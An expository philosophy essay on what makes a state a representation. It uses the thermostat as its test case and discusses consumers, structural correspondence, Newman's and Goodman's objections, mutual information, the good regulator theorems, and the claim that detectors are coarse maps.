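# Degrees of representation and the worry that everything represents

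## What it takes for a state to represent, and why thermostats are the test case

In the philosophy of mind and in cognitive science, a representation is a state or structure that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The usual examples include mental states such as beliefs, memories and perceptions, and public objects such as maps, road signs and sentences. Cognitive scientists explain much of behaviour by positing representations inside the brain, and engineers talk in much the same way about the insides of artificial neural networks. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an inner state a representation. Many say that a state represents a thing in the world when it corresponds to that thing in some orderly way and the system uses that correspondence.

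A household thermostat seems to meet this condition. It contains a metal strip whose bend corresponds to the room's temperature, and the bend switches the furnace on and off. Either thermostats represent, in some minimal way, or the condition is too weak. One appealing response is to let representation come in degrees, with thermostats near the bottom, people near the top, and insects and neural networks in between. Judging that proposal requires a few concepts that philosophers use in fairly exact senses.

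### Vehicles, contents and consumers

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing in nerve cells, or the bend of a metal strip. The content is what the vehicle represents. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the representation is accurate. A map that shows the river north of the station is accurate on that point if the river does run north of the station. Only the vehicle has causal effects. In Egan's example of an adding machine, two physical states cause a third, and the fact that someone can map those states onto two numbers and their sum is separate from that causal process.

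According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation. For example, a state is the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days.

Two questions about a supposed representation are easily confused. The status question is why the state represents at all, and the content question is why it represents this thing and not some other. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, uses a compass to distinguish them. The needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, which answers the content question. That dependence doesn't explain how the needle works as a representation, since someone could understand the magnetism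 perfectly without knowing what a compass is for. To answer the status question, one has to add that a hiker looks at the needle and learns which way to walk.

The hiker is a consumer, which is anything that takes up the vehicle and does something with it. The term comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the distinction with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. On this analysis, the listeners' behaviour fixes the content of each call. The first call means that a leopard is about, because running up a tree is the right thing to do when there is a leopard. The consumer in this example is a whole animal. Inside a single brain or device, the consumer has to be another component, and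 Ramsey complains that Millikan leaves it unclear what consumption is in that case.

### Detectors and maps

A detector, which philosophers also call an indicator or a receptor, is a state that one kind of condition sets off and that then triggers a specific effect. The best-known example comes from the frog's eye. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the animal. One group of fibres, which they were tempted to call "bug perceivers", fired when a small dark object, about three degrees across or less, entered the fibre's patch of the visual field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. These fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object, or to a colour photograph of flowers and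 grass, even when the researchers waved it about. They responded very well when the researchers placed a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, but not at all when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together.

The frog in these recordings lay still on a cork platform, so nobody traced the signal from the fibre to the tongue. The case for calling the fibre a bug detector rests on the match between what excites it and what the frog will eat. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will leap at any object of the right size that moves like an insect, but will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. A much later study, *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, still treats bug detection as a hypothesis about these cells.

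The frog also shows how hard it can be to say what a state represents. When a frog snaps at a dangling pellet, it has made a mistake if the state behind the snap represents *fly*, but not if the state represents *small dark moving thing*. Egan reports that philosophers who ground content in biological function have variously defended *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. Egan thinks the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Fly* suits a biologist studying the frog's place in its environment, and *small dark moving thing* suits one studying how its visual system works.

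A city map does its job in another way. Its dots stand for places, but a traveller also relies on the relations among the dots, which match relations among the places. This match is a structural correspondence, and a structural representation is a set of vehicles whose structural correspondence to some domain a system uses to do a task. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation among the vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair of vehicles a and b,

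V(a, b) ↔ H(f(a), f(b)).

On a map printed with north at the top, the function f takes the station dot to the station and the museum dot to the museum. V is the relation "is higher on the page than", and H is the relation "lies further north than". The correspondence holds if the station dot is higher than the museum dot exactly when the station lies further north than the museum, and likewise for every other pair. The double arrow is needed because, with an arrow only from V to H, the correspondence could hold even if two dots were level and one of the places lay well to the north of the other.

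The formula leaves out use. Ramsey imagines driftwood on an uninhabited beach that happens to lie in a pattern mapping the way to a nearby lake. Despite this correspondence, the wood intuitively represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the way. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, explain this kind of use in causal terms. A system exploits a correspondence when the correspondence is causally relevant to the system's success. One can test for this by distorting the map, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the traveller gets lost more often. Both the similarity and the success can vary by degrees. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that more similarity helps only up to a point, since a map that copied every detail of a city would be too unwieldy to use.

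They find the same arrangement in the rat's hippocampus, where the tendency of certain cells to fire together mirrors the distances between locations. Nothing inside the rat's head looks at this map, but the rat's success at finding food in a maze without landmarks depends on how well the map matches those distances.

### The thermostat, part by part

The strip in a traditional thermostat consists of two metals, usually brass and steel, bonded face to face. When the temperature changes by ΔT, a piece of metal of length L₀ changes in length by

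ΔL = αL₀ΔT,

where α is the metal's coefficient of expansion. UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* puts α at 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and at 10.8 to 12.5 millionths for steel. Warm a ten-centimetre strip by ten degrees, and the brass on its own would grow by about 18 thousandths of a millimetre, the steel by about 12. Since neither layer can slide past the other, the strip bends, and its end travels much further than either metal lengthens.

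Manufacturers usually wind the strip into a coil. One end connects to a power source and to the mechanism that adjusts the set point. The free end sits near an electrical contact connected to the furnace's control board. When the room has cooled far enough below the set point, the free end touches the contact, the circuit closes and the furnace starts. As the room warms up, the free end pulls away and the furnace stops. Turning the dial changes the gap between the coil and the contact. Indiana Public Media's *How Does A Thermostat Work?* describes a version in which the dial moves the contact.

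The thermostat also has a short wire, called the anticipator, that gently heats the coil while the furnace runs so that the furnace shuts off a little before the room reaches the set point. This complicates the view that the coil's bend represents room temperature. While the furnace is on, the coil is slightly warmer than the room, and the thermostat controls the room's temperature better because of this difference.

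A dial thermometer can use the same kind of coil. The outer end stays fixed, and the inner end turns a shaft that moves a pointer along a scale. No part of the thermometer responds to the pointer's position, so its only consumer is the person who reads it. In a thermostat, the switch responds to the coil's bend even when no one is home.

The thermostat has a vehicle, a candidate consumer and a structural correspondence. The function f takes each bend to a temperature, V is "is more tightly curled than", and H is "is warmer than" or "is colder than", depending on which metal is on the outside. The correspondence also helps explain why the furnace comes on at the right times, since a strip that warmed and cooled with the room but kept its shape would be useless as a switch. Artiga nevertheless counts thermostats among the detectors, which many philosophers want to distinguish sharply from maps,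 though some critics argue that a detector already is a very coarse map. The thermostat is a good test case because every part of it is in plain view, so anyone who thinks something is missing has to name it and cannot appeal to some undiscovered fact about the thermostat's psychology.

A quick reply is that the thermostat has at most derived content, the kind an artefact gets from its makers or users. A road sign means what it does because people have agreed to read it that way. Original content doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. On the ordinary view, as Ramsey explains it, the thought that Columbus is the capital of Ohio is about Columbus without anyone assigning it a meaning. The coil is in the thermostat because a manufacturer wanted to control a furnace, and wanting is itself a state with content, so a theory of original content that relied on functions of this sort would be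 circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Theorists who explain content by function therefore turn to biological functions, usually defined as what natural selection favoured a trait for doing. Unlike the thermostat's coil, the frog's cells plausibly have a function of this kind.

This reply settles less than it seems to. A city map has only derived content, yet it is a standard example of a representation. And if natural selection had produced a temperature switch of the same design in some animal, the point about makers would no longer apply, but one could still ask whether the switch represented anything. Some philosophers also reject the distinction between original and derived content. Daniel Dennett, as Ramsey notes, denies that any content is original.

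### The job description challenge

Ramsey turns the status question into the job description challenge, which requires anyone who posits inner representations to explain what a state does in a physical system that makes it a representation and not just a link in a causal chain. Suppose a biologist claims to have found a pump in some organ but, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a chemical. That answer describes how a sponge works and doesn't explain what makes the thing a pump. A cognitive scientist who posits a representation must likewise explain, in mechanical or computational terms, how the state's having content bears on what it does.

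An account of representation can fail by bringing in an inner reader who understands the representation, because the reader's understanding would still need explaining. It can also fail by defining representation so loosely that representations turn up everywhere, which philosophers call panrepresentationalism. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls the need to avoid both too strict and too loose a standard the Goldilocks Constraint. Ramsey asks whether describing a system in representational terms brings some explanatory benefit, and concedes that the answer takes a judgement call. Ramsey sets aside whether such a description is possible or strictly necessary, because both answers are trivial. Any system can be described this way, even a rock, which could be said to "believe" that it should sit very still, and a description in terms of physics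 is always available in principle.

The judgement relies on our ordinary idea of representation, which raises the question of why scientists should care about that idea. Ramsey replies with an imaginary "representational theory of disease" whose author calls viruses and bacteria "representations". The viruses do explain the illness, but not by representing anything. Robert Rupert, one of several critics Ward lists, answers that a theoretical term in science need not match ordinary usage. If Rupert is right, much of the case against thermostats rests on weak evidence, namely the feeling that they obviously do not represent.

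Ramsey holds that maps pass the test and detectors fail it. He concludes that classical computational theories, which explain thinking as operations on symbols, are justified in positing inner representations, but that connectionist models, the networks of simple linked units that were forerunners of today's neural networks, mostly are not. His argument dates from 2007 and concerns much smaller systems than current ones, but the question it raises has become more pressing now that researchers train probes, small models that read a property off a network's internal activations. A successful probe establishes that the activations correspond to the property. It is natural to conclude that the network represents the property, but the probe leaves open whether the network uses the correspondence, and whether the kind of use found in a thermostat would be enough.

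If representation is all or nothing, there must be a line somewhere between the thermostat and the person, with each network on one side of it. There may be no such line if representation comes in degrees, but anyone who holds that view has to explain what a person has more of than a thermostat does, whether the word "representation" still explains anything if it applies even slightly to thermostats, and whether an intermediate degree would justify the claim that a network partly represents something.

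## Why bare correlation and bare similarity are found everywhere

Correspondence and use are separate requirements, and correspondence alone excludes very little. Philosophers call a criterion for representing liberal when simple devices or detectors can meet it. Critics make three complaints about liberal criteria and often conflate them. The first is that they lead to panrepresentationalism, the result that everything represents, including rocks and driftwood. The second is that they overcount, excluding rocks but still admitting too many things, such as thermostats and hormones. The third, the trivialization objection, is that calling something a representation is uninformative even where the criterion applies.

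Answering one of these complaints does not necessarily answer the others. A criterion that counts thermostats but not rocks as representing avoids panrepresentationalism, but a critic may still think that it counts too many things. A criterion so strict that only human beliefs met it would avoid both problems, but someone could still object that the causes and effects of nerve cells explain everything people do, and that the word "representation" adds nothing. A property can also belong to everything and still be informative. Every stone has mass, and knowing how much tells you how hard the stone will be to lift. So even if everything represented, the word could still be useful, provided that things represented to different degrees and the differences explained something. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, likewise treats the charge of idle explanation and the charge of absurd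 cases as two arguments that need different replies.

### Three cups and three cities

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman showed that two collections can easily share a structure. Bertrand Russell had held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing about its intrinsic qualities. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that someone who knew only this structure would know hardly more than how many things the world contains.

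His argument works with any objects. Suppose we have a red, a white and a blue cup, and the cities of Brussels, Berlin and Athens. The relation H, "is nearer to Paris than", holds between Brussels and Berlin, Brussels and Athens, and Berlin and Athens, in that order. We can pair the red cup with Brussels, the white cup with Berlin and the blue cup with Athens, and then define a relation V on the cups by listing the pairs it holds of: red and white, red and blue, white and blue. V holds between two cups exactly when H holds between their cities, so there is a structural correspondence between the cups and the cities, though nobody has moved or even looked at the cups.

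Any one-to-one pairing of the three cups with the three cities will work. There are six such pairings, and each has its own V. More generally, for any function f that maps the vehicles onto the things, we can define V to hold of vehicles a and b exactly when H holds of f(a) and f(b), which guarantees the correspondence. This requires only that there be at least as many vehicles as things, and a rock has plenty of atoms to serve as vehicles.

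An obvious protest is that V is only a list and not a real relation. Newman considered this. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he asked whether a restriction to real relations would help. It doesn't, because once the objects have names, real relations with the required pattern are easy to find. Newman's own example has four events, named a, α, β and γ, and a pattern that links a to each of the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation with that pattern. The cups allow the same trick for all six pairings:

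| Cup for Brussels | Cup for Berlin | Cup for Athens | A relation among the cups that copies "is nearer to Paris than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | white | has a colour with a shorter name than |
| white | blue | red | has a colour with a longer name than |
| blue | red | white | has a colour that comes earlier in the alphabet than |
| white | red | blue | has a colour that comes later in the alphabet than |
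| blue | white | red | has a colour nearer the pole on the French flag than |
| red | white | blue | has a colour further from the pole on the French flag than |

These relations are real but trivial. Newman thought Russell could not exclude them by counting only important relations. On Russell's view, we know only which things the relations in the unperceived world hold between, so we cannot compare their importance. Importance would have to be a basic quality of the world that nobody could analyse further, which Newman found absurd.

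Newman's result applies to claims of the form "there is some relation with this structure". *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension*, a later paper on the argument, responds that a claim can easily be false if the speaker refers to one particular relation and then attributes a structure to it. For instance, the claim that the cups' heights match the cities' distances from Paris is false if the cups are all the same height. The paper adds that people can pick out a relation by what they do, without describing it, as a map-reader settles which way up the map goes just by using it. Newman had himself allowed that statements about structure are worth making when they concern "a given, definite, relation". A theory that explains representation by structural correspondence therefore has to specify which relation among the vehicles counts and which relation in the world it has to match, and the theorist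 can't simply choose them.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman denied that comparisons of overall similarity, such as the claim that a map of Brussels resembles Brussels more than a cup does, mean anything on their own. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he considered measuring the similarity of two things by counting the properties they share, where having a property is just belonging to a class. Suppose the universe contained only the map, the cup and Brussels. The map and Brussels would share exactly two classes, the class of those two things and the class of all three. The cup and Brussels would also share exactly two. In a universe of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in the class or out of it. By this count, any two things are exactly as similar as any other two.

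We get a different answer only if we give some properties more weight than others, and the weights depend on who is comparing and why. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander may notice the bags' colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where each bag is going and whose it is. They will disagree about which bags are most alike, and none of them is wrong. Goodman also pointed out that the word "similar" adds nothing once we specify how things are similar. Saying that two bags are similar in weighing twenty kilos means only that both weigh twenty kilos.

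Goodman added that even perfect resemblance doesn't make one thing a representation of another, since one dime is not a picture of another dime. This matters for any view that says representation comes in degrees because similarity does. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, the degree of structural similarity depends on how much of one thing's structure another preserves. Goodman's argument allows such a measure, but only after someone has decided which relations to count and how much weight to give each.

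### What a two-state contact carries information about

Many neuroscientists and computer scientists begin with correlation and not with similarity. The usual measure of correlation, in a broad sense that includes any statistical dependence, is mutual information. Let X be the state of a room, cold or warm, and let Y be the state of the electrical contact in its thermostat, closed or open. Their mutual information in bits is

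I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of a room state and a contact state. The fraction compares how often two states occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other. For independent variables the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information.

Suppose the room is cold half the time, and the contact is closed whenever the room is cold and open whenever it is warm. "Cold and closed" then has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the two were independent, so it contributes ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, to the mutual information. "Warm and open" contributes another half. The other two combinations never occur, so they contribute nothing. The total is 1 bit, the most that a contact with two states can carry. If the contact were in the wrong state a tenth of the time, whether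 the room was cold or warm, the total would fall to about 0.53 bits.

The same contact carries information about much else. If the furnace runs exactly when the contact is closed, the contact also carries 1 bit about the furnace, by the same calculation. If day and night are equally long, and the room is cold for three quarters of the night and one quarter of the day, the contact carries about 0.19 bits about whether it is night. It will also carry a little information about the weather and the gas bill. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the furnace carries 1 bit about the contact too.

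*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conceptions of representation, the least demanding of which equates representing with carrying information. This conception has the odd result that causes represent their effects and effects represent their causes, so green leaves represent past sunlight. It also implies that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture all at once.

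The conception also doesn't allow for mistakes. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup on the right. A natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, yet their visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's. Similarly, a faulty contact that closed only when the room was warm would still carry 1 bit of information about the room, although it would be useless for heating it.

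Correlation is less common than Newman's kind of similarity. Any three cups share a structure with any three cities, but two coins tossed separately carry no information about each other. Still, most things change their surroundings or are changed by them, so an account based on information alone would make nearly all of them representations of something.

### Every good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that anything that controls a system well must make a model of it. They inferred that a living brain, in so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must form models of its environment. If "model" meant the kind of thing a map is, one could use their theorem to prove that thermostats represent, and so have more than a bare correlation with what they control.

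In their setting, a system is in one of several states s, which have fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to s with an action r, possibly at random, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as it can be, which roughly means that the outcomes vary as little as possible.

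All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from one to the other, in the right direction, would make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. We can therefore pick one action for each state and discard the rest without changing the outcomes. This gives us a function h from the states of the system to the actions of the regulator.

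In the theorem, "model" means only that this function exists. For a thermostat, h maps cold to "furnace on" and warm to "furnace off". The function may also map many states to a single action, and then it need not preserve any of the system's structure. If leaving the furnace off produced the same outcome in every state, a switch stuck at "off" would count as a model of the room. The title also overstates the result, because the proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex. They also remarked that there are so many notions of isomorphism that it might seem one could make "practically any assertion one likes" and then make it true by adjusting the definitions.

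Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but with a different notion of a model. They ask whether an observer can consistently interpret the regulator's states as beliefs about its environment. The observer begins by choosing a "good set" of combinations of regulator state and environment state, for example all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is good if there is some non-empty set R of combinations, inside the good set, that the regulator and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each regulator state x as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany x in R:

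ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

If a room stays between 19 and 22 degrees whenever its thermostat's contact is closed, and between 20 and 23 whenever it is open, an observer can interpret the closed contact as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always update sensibly. After each action and input, the new belief includes every state of the environment that someone with the old belief could not rule out.

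The regulator no longer has to be the simplest of its kind, and its model now involves something like learning from evidence. But the model depends on the observer, who decides what counts as success and which set R to use. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system. They also note that their theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its "belief" never changes, and they call its model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and suggest that many systems fall in between, though they don't propose a measure of triviality.

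The theorem's definitions allow an observer to choose a good set that contains every possible combination. Anything, including a rock, is then a good regulator and has a model.

### What a requirement of use removes

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that similarities are common enough to threaten panrepresentationalism, so they count only similarities that a system can exploit. This restriction settles which relations count, which Newman's argument showed that bare structural similarity leaves open. The switch in a thermostat responds to how far the coil has bent and not to the alphabetical order of the metals' names, so the way the device works settles which relation among the vehicles counts. The device succeeds or fails at keeping a room at a certain temperature, which settles what the bend has to match. These same facts answer Goodman's question about which respects of similarity matter.

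Tree rings do not meet this requirement. The number of rings corresponds closely to the tree's age, and the outer rings carry water, but no part of the tree does anything that depends on the match between the number of rings and the tree's age. Artiga excludes tree rings and smoke for a similar reason. The theories he defends require one mechanism whose function is to produce a state and another whose function is to respond to it, and tree rings and smoke lack such a pair of mechanisms.

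A thermometer that nobody reads also doesn't represent anything. The cups don't either, unless somebody uses them to, for example by lining them up on a shelf to remember the order of stops on a trip. These exceptions are enough to refute panrepresentationalism.

The thermostat meets the requirement, since its control of the room depends on the match between bend and temperature. The requirement also rules out some of the other things that the contact carries information about. If the owners insulate the house so well that it is no colder by night than by day, the contact stops carrying information about the time, but the thermostat works as well as before. The furnace is harder to rule out, because cutting the wire between it and the contact ends both their correlation and the thermostat's success. To avoid saying that the contact represents the furnace, one has to add that the relevant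 correspondence is with a condition that the behaviour must suit, not with the behaviour itself.

Even if a representation must have a producer and a consumer with biological functions, too many things may still count as representations. Artiga discusses Kim Sterelny's example of saliva, which the salivary glands produce and which prepares the digestive system for food. He also discusses Peter Schulte's example of vasopressin, a hormone that the hypothalamus releases when the blood becomes too concentrated, and that makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Both have producers and consumers of this kind, so saliva might represent food, and vasopressin might represent concentrated blood.

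Artiga suggests that extra conditions could exclude some of these cases. Food benefits the person who receives it directly, whereas the benefit of a signal that there is food comes mostly from the food. A condition based on this difference might exclude substances that act directly. Artiga accepts that hormones would still count, and biologists already describe them as chemical messengers.

Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, argues that many detectors are full representations, including some in bacteria that steer by the Earth's magnetic field and in the Venus flytrap, which closes when an insect touches its trigger hairs. Other philosophers who count detectors as representations treat them as a limiting case, representations only "in the way zero is a number", as Millikan puts it. Whether these views count too many representations depends on how many one expected to find, and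 requiring that representations be used doesn't determine how many to expect.

Theorists also disagree about what use involves, so whether the thermostat counts as representing depends on the theory. It doesn't count on a theory that recognises only biological functions. Nicholas Shea's theory, as Egan reports it, also recognises functions that a designer intended, which would include the thermostat's. But Shea also requires the system to process its states according to an algorithm, and it is doubtful whether a strip that opens and closes a switch does that.

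The trivialization objection remains. Showing that the thermostat exploits the bend of its coil means describing the coil, the switch, the furnace, and what would happen if the coil stopped following the temperature. A critic can accept that description and still ask what anyone learns by adding that the bend represents the temperature.

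## The argument that a detector is a very coarse map

Many philosophers try to answer the trivialization objection by separating maps from detectors. On their view, a structural representation such as the rat's inner map of a maze really represents, while a detector such as a thermostat's coil does not, or does so only marginally. Artiga calls this position structuralism, and it requires maps and detectors to differ in kind. Several critics argue that they don't, because a detector is just a map with very little detail.

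### From one gram to a hundred kilograms

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, make the case with an imaginary series of springs for a weighing scale. The first spring lengthens by a centimetre for each whole gram that hangs from it. It doesn't move between whole grams, so loads of 1.2 and 1.7 grams stretch it equally. The second spring lengthens by a centimetre for every two grams, the next for every four, and so on. The last one keeps its original length until the load reaches 100 kilograms, and then lengthens by a centimetre. The argument goes like this:

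1. The one-gram spring corresponds structurally to weight, and it represents weight if a scale makes use of the correspondence.
2. Each later spring differs from its predecessor only in having larger steps.
3. Larger steps make a structural correspondence coarser without destroying it.
4. The 100-kilogram spring is a switch, and therefore a detector.
5. So this detector is a structural representation, though an extremely coarse one.

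Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that detectors in general are a limiting case of structural representations.

The one-gram spring can represent weight even though weight varies smoothly and the spring moves in jumps. A digital watch also moves in jumps, and it still represents the time. Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* allows for this with a definition that gives every such representation a resolution, r. When the representing quantity goes up, the represented quantity must have gone up too, but a rise in the represented quantity need not change the representing quantity unless it is larger than r. Maley notes that stopwatches with different resolutions all measure the same thing. Larger steps don't destroy the correspondence either, according to Nirshberg and Shapiro, who compare the coarser springs to a map of Madison, Wisconsin, that is still a map of the city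 even though it shows only the lakes and leaves out the streets and buildings.

The 100-kilogram spring also fits the best-known definition of a detector, which comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In his original sense, a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is 1. When the spring is long, the load is certain to be at least 100 kilograms, and when it is short, the load is certain to be less.

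Arguments that proceed by small steps often go wrong. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but applying that rule repeatedly leads to calling a single grain a heap. The spring argument is safer because we can check the last spring directly against the definition of structural correspondence, without relying on the steps in between. Let f map the short length to the band of loads under 100 kilograms, and the long length to the band of loads from 100 kilograms up. Let V be "is longer than" and H be "contains heavier loads than". The two lengths make four ordered pairs, counting each length paired with itself. V holds only of the pair (long, short), and H holds only of the corresponding pair of bands. V and H agree on all four pairs, so the correspondence exists.

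The same check works all along the series. The table below covers the sixteen loads from 0 to 15 grams, which make 120 pairs.

| Spring lengthens every | Lengths it can have | Pairs of loads that produce different lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 16 | 120 |
| 2 grams | 8 | 112 |
| 4 grams | 4 | 96 |
| 8 grams | 2 | 64 |
| 16 grams | 1 | 0 |

With loads this light, the eight-gram spring acts as a switch. The sixteen-gram spring never moves, yet it also meets the definition. Its only length is not longer than itself, and its only band of loads is not heavier than itself, so V and H agree on the one pair there is. A rigid bar would meet it for the same reason. Only the requirement of use, which Nirshberg and Shapiro accept, excludes such cases, since nothing can use a length that never changes.

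### Oil lights, fuel gauges and shade

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, had already reached the same conclusion from the theory of measurement. On the standard theory, one quantity can measure another only if a homomorphism links them, meaning a mapping that preserves structure but may send many values to one. The strip in a thermostat varies with the temperature, and so does the activity of certain nerve cells that help fruit flies avoid extreme heat. Philosophers class both as detectors. But anyone who accepts that a thermometer measures temperature must also accept that the relations among such a detector's states match the relations among temperatures, just as the relations among points on a map match those among places.

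Some detectors have only two states, like the oil light on a car's dashboard. Nirshberg and Shapiro approvingly quote Morgan's comparison of the oil light with the fuel gauge. The gauge can be in more states, but the light is still a measuring instrument, "just a less discriminating" one. They say the same of the frog's bug detector. Its firing rate may not vary with how tasty the fly is, but whether it fires still corresponds to a difference in the world. Morgan adds that some cells known as two-state detectors may do something subtler. Researchers trained a small network to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. It developed units that responded very much like the "edge detectors" of the visual cortex, but within the network they seemed to extract information about curvature.

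Morgan also argues that the standard objection to detectors applies equally to maps. Ramsey had pointed out that someone can plant a tree to have shade at a certain time of day. The gardener exploits the shadow's dependence on the sun but doesn't use the shadow to find out where the sun is. So a system can exploit a reliable dependence without using it as a representation. Morgan replies that the length of the shadow also corresponds structurally to the height of the sun, so the gardener exploits a structural correspondence without using that as a representation either. A defender of maps will answer that the gardener isn't trying to do anything about the sun, and that a correspondence counts as a representation only if it guides behaviour towards the thing represented. But Dretske's theory of detectors contains the same condition. The frog's cells count as bug detectors because they guide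 the tongue, and because the strike succeeds only if there is a bug.

Morgan suspects that detectors and maps seem so different because people confuse structural representations with mental models, which a person uses to remember a street or imagine a journey. Structural representations in the defined sense occur even in plants, so having one is not evidence of a mind.

### A thermostat with scrambled shapes

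Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that the shapes of a thermostat's strip mirror the temperature, but they deny that the mirroring helps the thermostat control the room. In an ordinary thermostat, the strip's shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17. Suppose someone alters the strip so that the reverse is true. The thermostat will still control the room, provided that the strip takes its new 33-degree shape only at 33 degrees and that this shape puts the furnace in the right state for that temperature. The similarity between the pattern of shapes and the pattern of temperatures is then "epiphenomenal", because it exists but has no effect on how well the thermostat works. By contrast, if someone scrambles the dots on a map, the traveller gets lost.

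The example needs at least three states, and the 100-kilogram spring has only two. Scrambling could at most swap them, and the correspondence would survive because "is shorter than" would then match "is heavier than". So this reply has more force against detectors with many states, which look most like maps, than against switches.

It also relies heavily on its provisos. A household thermostat has only one contact, so if the shapes were out of order, the coil would not reach it at some cold temperatures and the furnace would stay off, unless someone fitted a separate contact for each shape. The dial would fail too, because it works only if a wider gap takes a colder room to close. The order of the bends therefore matters in an ordinary thermostat, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski show only that a differently wired device could do without it. The same is true of maps. A traveller with a scrambled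 map could still arrive, given a list of corrections for every pair of dots, but for a map of a hundred places the list would need 4,950 entries. An accurate map makes that list unnecessary. Ordered bends similarly reduce the number of contacts a thermostat needs, though the saving is far smaller.

Nirshberg and Shapiro suggest instead that if the scrambled thermostat controls the furnace correctly, its states must still resemble the temperatures, and that the resemblance becomes obvious to anyone who has the right "key". They adapt an example from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. Sixteen cells are arranged in a four-by-four sheet, with the middle four on and the rest off, so that the active cells form a square. If the same cells are laid out in a single row, one column after another, the sixth, seventh, tenth and eleventh are on, and nobody would see a square in them. But if later processes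 still treat the sixth and tenth cells as neighbours, the row contains all the information about the shape that the sheet did. Conversely, a pattern that looks square might depict a diamond to a system that took "above" to mean "diagonal to". What the cells resemble therefore depends on how the system reads them, and can't be determined just by looking at them.

If any key is allowed, anything resembles anything, as with Newman's cups. Maley does this with a thermometer whose heights are out of order, by defining a new relation among the heights that restores the structure. Nirshberg and Shapiro can rule this out by requiring that the system itself use the relation, as the later processes do in Kosslyn's example. But then the scrambled thermostat gives them less than they want, because its wiring only sorts the strip's shapes into those that start the furnace and those that stop it. The shapes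 for 33, 34 and 40 degrees all fall into the same group, and nothing in the wiring places 33 closer to 34 than to 40. The wiring therefore shows a correspondence with the division between cold and warm, not with the scale of degrees.

### Alarm calls and the order of events

Alarm calls like those in Papineau's example illustrate the limit that Nirshberg and Shapiro themselves place on structural representation. Vervet monkeys have three calls, which warn of eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards than snakes. Shea observes that one could find some relation among the calls that mirrors this order. But the monkeys respond to each call separately, and nothing they do depends on how the calls relate to one another. Shea therefore concludes that the set of calls is not a structural representation of the predators.

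Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that the set of calls is not a structural representation, since matching the predators' heights would not help the monkeys. But they maintain that each call on its own is one, because it corresponds to the presence of one predator, just as each length of a spring corresponds to a range of weights. By the same standard, the scrambled thermostat's many shapes do not form a structural representation of the temperature scale, because the furnace responds to each shape separately. Both cases leave only pairs, such as call and silence matched with leopard and no leopard. Each pair preserves only the fact that two conditions differ, which every working detector preserves.

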